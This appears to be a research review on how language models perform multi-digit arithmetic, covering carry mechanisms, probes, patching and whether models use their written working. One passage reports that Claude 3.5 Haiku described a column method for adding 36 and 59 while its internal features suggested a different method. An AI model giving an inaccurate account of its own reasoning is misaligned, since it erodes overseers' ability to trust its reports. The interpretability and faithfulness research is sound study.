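Older open models do much worse. Mistral 7B got 2% of 20-digit sums right. Peixu et al. (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, attribute this to attention heads that don't cover the whole sequence of digits, and they raised accuracy to 38% by intervening during the forward pass. So at least part of the problem may be finding the right digits rather than adding them.

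For shorter numbers, Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B has largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They found similar groups in two other models that read three-digit numbers as single tokens. In OLMo 2 7B, copying one group's activations from a different addition problem changed only the intended digit in 44% to 54% of cases. In Llama 3 70B, this worked in only 15% to 33.5%, even though both models solved at least 99% of the sums. The larger model may process digits less separately, or the method may have missed more of the relevant neurons.

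None of those sums contained a carry, so each column could be solved without the others. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the same mechanisms also handle carries. If so, changing the units sum from 8 to 12 should raise the tens digit by 1. But Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, points out that their patches did not adjust carries properly.

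The middle layers of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B do seem to contain information about carries. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan used linear probes to read column sums and carries from these layers, typically with a peak accuracy of about 95%. However, the probes themselves may have computed the carries from the digits in each column.

### One column ahead

A worked sum shows where a carry can go wrong. In 347+255, the tens column adds up to 9, so its carry depends on the units:

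| Column | Column sum | Carry received | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The correct answer is 602. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and checks only the next column to the right for a carry. The tens add up to 9, which produces no carry on its own, so the model writes 5 for the hundreds digit. The units add up to 12, so it includes the carry and correctly writes 0 for the tens digit. It then writes 2 for the units digit. The resulting answer, 502, has two correct digits but is off by 100.

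Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models use a shortcut of this kind. It works fairly well for two numbers but fails when there are more. The arithmetic of carries explains why. With *n* numbers (up to ten), the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to *n* − 1. Looking at the neighbouring column alone leaves the carry uncertain in this share of random cases:

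(*n* − 1) / 10

That is 10% for two numbers, 20% for three and 30% for four. A model that guesses in these cases will sometimes be right, but a long answer gives it many chances to be wrong.

Subtraction poses a similar problem, because a model has to write the minus sign before any digit and so must already have compared the two numbers. *Can LLMs Subtract Numbers?* (2025) tested eight pretrained models and found that they subtracted much less accurately than they added. Most errors came when the first number was smaller than the second, and the models often gave the right digits without the minus sign. Probes could still detect in the models' vectors that the answer should be negative.

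### A carry that falls just short

An answer like 502 could also come from a model that uses all the columns but estimates the carry imprecisely. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose this for Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model that writes numbers digit by digit. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

In their account, the model combines all the columns to the right of a digit into a single quantity, which they call the carry potential:

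Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 347+255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate of Φ were only 0.05 too low, at 0.97, the model would round it down to 0 and write 502 instead of 602.

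Wen and colleagues treat the error in the estimate as random, with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

*P*(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The first term covers carries that the model misses, and the second covers carries that it wrongly adds. The researchers estimated σ at about 0.05. At that level of noise, a model would get the carry in 347+255 wrong about 34% of the time, but it would almost never go wrong when Φ is 1.5.

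Qwen's errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, and the formula fitted them fairly well (R² = 0.80). But the clustering doesn't rule out a one-column lookahead, because that shortcut fails only when the neighbouring column leaves the carry uncertain, and Φ is fairly close to a whole number in those cases too.

The researchers also trained probes on the model's last layer, at a digit in the middle of the answer:

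| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model is about to write | 98.8% |
| The last digit of the column's own sum | 98.6% |
| The carry into the column | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
| Whether the model's digit is right | 82.4% |

They then used the probes to correct the model. If the model's digit didn't match the column sum with any plausible carry, they replaced it with the digit the probes implied. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%.

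In a further test, the researchers combined the probe's column sum with the true carry, and 96.0% of digits were right. When they combined the true column sum with the probe's carry, 90.5% were right. These figures don't measure what the model could achieve alone, because the researchers supplied one of the two true values each time, but they suggest that the model adds the digits in a column well and has more trouble with the carry.

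Wen and colleagues' attempt to change the carry directly is less convincing. They took columns whose own digits add up to 3, 13 or 23, so that a carry of 1 makes the answer digit 4 and a carry of 2 makes it 5, and averaged the vectors for each carry. Pushing a vector from one average towards the other changed the digit as predicted, and digits near the threshold changed more easily. But the two averages differ in the answer digit as well as the carry, and the researchers made the change in the last layer, so the push could simply have raised the score of 5 relative to 4. They acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that computes the carry.

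### Multiplication and the space between digits

Carries are larger in multiplication. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands column contains four products of single digits, each of which can be as large as 81. If *S* is the sum of the products in a column and *c* is the carry it receives, then

digit = (*S* + *c*) mod 10

next carry = (*S* + *c*) / 10, rounded down

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers from scratch on such products, where the carry could reach 30. The networks had six layers and 4.8 million parameters. They trained on a million examples, chosen so that many involved a lot of carries, and had to give the answer without written working.

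Accuracy depended heavily on how the numbers were formatted. With a space between digits, as in "0 1 2 3 * 0 4 5 6 =", three networks got 89%, 80% and 78% of unseen products completely right. The only network trained without spaces got 1% right. It learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never the middle ones, which depend on the most digit products and the largest carries.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces give the network somewhere to work out each digit. Without spaces, the vector at one digit has to represent that digit and also produce the next one, whereas the vector at a space only has to produce the next digit. But the spaces also give the network more positions at which to compute, and the researchers have not yet tested which advantage matters.

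In the spaced networks, the vector at each space encodes the carry as an angle on a ring. To test whether the network uses this angle, the researchers patched the vector from one product into another with the same or nearly the same column sum but a different carry. For example, a column sum of 92 and a carry of 10 total 102, so the digit is 2. Patching in a carry of 5 should make the total 97 and the digit 7. For the thousands digit, patching produced the expected digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth.

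The next digit to the left showed a different pattern. Its carry first appeared at the space before the digit to its left, which comes earlier in the output and depends on the same carry. The network seems to compute the carry for one digit and reuse it for the next.

The patches are better evidence than the ring alone, but they don't distinguish the carry from the column's total. Because the column sums matched, the vector could contain 97 or its last digit instead of the carry of 5. The researchers also haven't identified which attention heads move the information.

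The experiment suggests that pretrained models may lack a dependable carry mechanism partly because their training text doesn't put spaces between digits or include unusually many sums with long carries. Failing to find such a mechanism in Llama is therefore weak evidence about what transformers in general can learn.

### Writing the carry down

Satariyan and colleagues' networks learned multiplication much more easily when they could write out their working, reaching 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps. The best network without working reached 89% after 100,000 steps.

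Written working helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. In a single pass, the model has a fixed number of layers to work out every carry. With working, it can add 347+255 one column at a time. It can write that 7+5 is 12 and carry the 1, then read that 1 from the text when it adds the tens. These come to 4+5+1, or 10, so it carries another 1, and the hundreds are 3+2+1, or 6.

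Each step of written addition uses two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A model could memorise all of them and still add numbers of any length, if it always picked the right digits and kept its place. Written addition can therefore be a general procedure even if the model recalls the result of every step.

Claude 3.5 Haiku described this column method when asked how it had added 36 and 59, although its internal features suggested it had used a different one. A model that writes out the columns before it answers can use the method it describes. But the working still contains small sums that the model has to do in one pass. After Merullo and colleagues removed weights from OLMo-2 7B, the model set out one word problem correctly but got the final addition wrong.

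A model can also start to skip steps as training continues. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a small transformer (86 million parameters) on written working in Indonesian that followed GASING, a left-to-right teaching method. The model solved more than 80% of unseen problems. According to the researchers, it first learned the written procedure and later began to retrieve intermediate results without working through them. Grokking happens in the opposite order, with memorised answers coming first.

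Much larger models now use long written arguments to solve research problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so recall cannot explain all the mathematics language models do. But a proof written in many steps doesn't show how a model gets from "36+59=" to 95 in a single pass.

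### Whether a model uses the carries it writes

Correct working followed by a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the working. Dalton tested this in the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B. Its developers have released versions from three stages of post-training, which used example answers, then preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

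Dalton gave each version 384 additions of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Half were random, and the rest tested particular patterns, such as a carry that crosses every column. Few of the four- and six-digit sums appeared in the public post-training data, so the models probably didn't learn those answers there, although they could have seen some in pretraining.

Each version answered each problem once without written working and once with it. Working raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, while the earlier versions' gains were not statistically significant. However, the final version's gain was not significantly larger than the first version's, so the evidence that later training made working more useful is weak. The comparison also left out problems on which a version didn't finish both answers. This removed one problem for the first version and 93 for the final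 version, which sometimes failed to stop writing.

Dalton then gave each version working written by the others. All three did about equally well with the same working, and best with working from the final version. Later training thus seems to have improved the working more than the ability to use it. However, the experiment can't rule out that the versions only copied an answer already in the working.

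Probes could read carries about equally well inside the first and final versions of the model, but changing those carries was much harder. Dalton used pairs of sums in which a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search, the method Feucht and colleagues used to swap sums in Llama, produced the predicted answer in one of 64 cases for the first version and eight of 64 for the final one. Patching the layer 27 vectors for the eight tokens before the relevant column never produced the predicted answer. Pushing the vectors along the probes' directions did not reliably change the carry.

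The model may still have an internal carry despite these failures. It may spread the information over more positions than Dalton changed, or represent it in a form these methods miss. The carry may also already be in the written working, where the model can reread it after an intervention.

So Dalton also tested the written carries by preventing the model from attending to parts of its working. Blocking only the step that uses a carry, such as "3+2+1=6", disrupted that column's digit only slightly more than blocking a random step did. The model may have recovered the carry from the previous step. When Dalton blocked both the step that produced the carry and the step that used it, the final version made significantly more errors in that column than it did with two random steps blocked. The first version showed a similar effect, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

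The final version appears to depend on its written carries, which it can often get from more than one place. The test is less precise than changing a 1 to a 0 would be, because blocking the two steps also affected other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing. Written working also doesn't necessarily help a model that depends on it. Blocking carry-related steps changed the model's predictions more after the second stage of training than after the first, but written working brought no comparable gain in accuracy.
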